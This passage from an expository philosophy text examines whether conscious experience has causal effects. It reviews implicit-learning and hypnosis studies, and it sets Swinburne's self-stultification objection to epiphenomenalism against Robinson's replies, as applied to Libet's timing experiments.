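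This account is consistent with evidence that people can learn something without being aware of it, as in the sequence experiments. Velmans also mentions work by Howard Shevrin, who presented stimuli too faint or brief for people to notice. The stimuli still influenced people's later associations and even their dreams. These findings show that some later effects do not require awareness of the stimulus, but they leave open whether awareness has an effect when people do notice one.

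Velmans's most striking example comes from hypnosis. Some people who are told under hypnosis that they will feel no pain say that they feel none. But when the hypnotist later addresses a separate part of the person, called the "hidden observer", it reports that there was pain. Velmans concludes that the pain entered memory without entering consciousness. David Spiegel thinks that the people felt the pain but were not aware of being aware of it. Graham Wagstaff thinks that there is no hidden observer and that people say what they believe the hypnotist expects. People would say the same things under all three explanations, so this is poor evidence that they can remember a pain they never felt.

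Other findings suggest that awareness makes a difference. Carlson noted that people who can state a pattern usually perform better than those who have learned it only implicitly. Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people who consciously reflected on their feelings responded differently from those who did not. In research that Mathieson cites, unconscious processes were sometimes better at learning complicated rules, but conscious processes were better at following cues to switch tasks.

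Mark Keane used a puzzle to argue that creative thinking needs consciousness. In the puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Researchers first gave people stories about similar problems, but people did not use the stories on the puzzle unless told to. Keane inferred that people find a helpful comparison only when they consciously search for one. But telling people to use the stories also reveals that the stories are relevant, in addition to starting a conscious search.

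None of these comparisons isolates the effect of awareness. People who can state a pattern may have paid closer attention to it, and people who reflect on their feelings spend longer thinking about them. Velmans accepts that processing with awareness often has different effects from processing without it, but attributes the difference to attention. Studies of people who plan when and where to act can't separate the effect of awareness from the effect of planning either, because everyone who made a plan was conscious of making it.

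The evidence that a late experience can still have effects is stronger for access consciousness than for phenomenal consciousness. Someone who can state a sequence can write it down, teach it to a friend or decide to ignore it, while someone who has only become faster at following it cannot. But these experiments do not test whether what it felt like to notice the sequence made a difference.

### Reporting the experience

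People in timing experiments report their urges a few seconds after moving, so an urge has time to help cause the report. Researchers also need the report to date the urge. In *The Libet paradigm and a dilemma for epiphenomenalism* (2024), Stockdale argues that such studies therefore cannot support epiphenomenalism.

If a participant's awareness of the urge helped to cause the report, then an experience had a physical effect and epiphenomenalism is false. If it did not, the researchers need some other reason to believe that the report gives the right time. To use the report as evidence for epiphenomenalism, they would therefore first have to rule out that awareness caused it, and the experiment does not do this. Mathieson agrees, and says the method assumes that people's consciousness of their intention causes them to note and report the position of the spot.

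This argument is a special case of an older objection, that epiphenomenalism is self-stultifying because nobody could have good reason to believe it if it were true. Suppose an epiphenomenalist says, "I am in terrible pain." On her own theory, the pain did not cause her words. It seems she would have said the same thing without the pain, and if so, her words are not evidence of it, even to her.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne applies the objection to memory and testimony in *Could anyone justifiably believe epiphenomenalism?* Scientists learn when other people formed their intentions by asking them, and rely on memory to compare the answers with other evidence. Swinburne holds that people are not justified in trusting an apparent memory if they believe that no past belief caused it, or in trusting testimony if they believe that the speaker's intention to tell the truth did not cause the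 words. He concludes that nobody could be justified in believing epiphenomenalism, except a rare scientist who could hold in mind at once the entire proof that a theory made certain predictions.

For this reason, Swinburne (2011) denies that experiments like Libet's show that intentions have no effect on the brain. Swinburne (2019) extends the argument to causal closure, which he calls self-defeating.

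Robinson rejects the assumption that people can know about an experience only if it caused their knowledge. He begins with the view that pain has effects. On this view, a brain event causes the pain, the pain causes a second brain event, and the second causes a third, which leads to the words "I am in terrible pain." The third event conveys knowledge of the pain even though the pain did not cause it directly. Robinson thinks this is because the third event would not have occurred unless the pain had recently occurred. That condition also holds if the first brain event caused the pain and, separately, the second brain event. An epiphenomenalist can therefore claim the same knowledge.

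Similarly, one mechanism in a church clock moves the hands and rings the bell. Someone who hears the bell strike three can be confident that the hands point to three, although the hands did not ring the bell.

Robinson also describes how people could learn to report their experiences correctly even if the experiences have no effects. A child sees red things while adults say "red", and the child's brain comes to connect the two. Red things cause brain events that produce sensations of red and, once the child has learned the word, produce the word too. So as long as the brain is working normally, the report matches the sensation. *Rejecting epiphobia* (Baysan, 2020) also defends epiphenomenalism against the charge that it rules out substantial self-knowledge.

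Chalmers instead thinks that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that an experience is itself part of a person's belief about it, so it can justify the belief without causing it. This may explain how participants know about their own urges, but not how researchers learn about them, because researchers have only the participants' words, which are physical.

Robinson's reply shows that an epiphenomenalist can trust people's reports of what they experience. But accepting it changes what the timing experiments show. Suppose brain event B occurs 200 milliseconds before a movement and causes both the urge and the report. The report then gives the time of B, so the experiment has found that one brain event, the readiness potential, began before another.

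If the urge arises immediately after B, it comes 200 milliseconds before the movement. If it arises 300 milliseconds after B, it comes 100 milliseconds after the movement. The participant would report the same clock position in both cases, because on this theory the urge has no effect on the report. Similarly, if the hands of the church clock ran five minutes behind the mechanism, nobody could tell by listening to the bell.

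An epiphenomenalist can still insist that the urge came after the readiness potential began, because the brain event B caused the urge and effects do not come before their causes. But this assumes that a brain event caused the urge and that the urge did not cause the report, so the experiment cannot be independent evidence for epiphenomenalism. Someone who thinks that the urge is B avoids this problem, but on that view the urge helps to cause the report.

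In 2006 the philosopher Michael Pauen raised a deeper difficulty for epiphenomenalists. They believe that the laws connecting brain events to experiences are independent of the laws of physics, so there could be a world with the same physics but no such connecting laws. To show that we do not live in that world, they would have to point to past occasions when a certain kind of brain event went with a certain kind of experience, which requires remembering the experiences. But on their theory, those memories would be the same whether or not the experiences had occurred.

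Alexander Staudacher replied that nobody can prove they are not a brain in a vat either, and physicists do not have to settle that question before doing physics. He also argued that one could raise similar doubts about the view that experiences have effects. Robinson adds that physicalists face such doubts too. For example, an experience might be a combination of brain activity and the phase of the moon, while memories depend only on the brain activity. Physicalists can reasonably hold their view without refuting this, so epiphenomenalists may not have to refute Pauen's possibility.

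Staudacher's reply works well against the suggestion that there might be no experiences to remember, but less well when the question is how long an experience takes to arise. Researchers have seriously proposed delays ranging from almost nothing to half a second, so a longer or shorter delay is an ordinary scientific possibility. According to epiphenomenalism, having an experience 300 milliseconds later would not change any memory or report.

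People who make only the local claim, that the urge did not cause the wrist to flex, can avoid all of this by accepting that the urge helped to cause the report. They can then trust the report as much as anyone else does. But participants report their urges by speaking or moving in some other way, so people who accept this can no longer argue that the urge could not have moved the wrist because experiences never affect muscles. They need a reason specific to the wrist. The urge's lateness is not such a reason, because the times Libet's students gave afterwards put the urge before the wrist movement.
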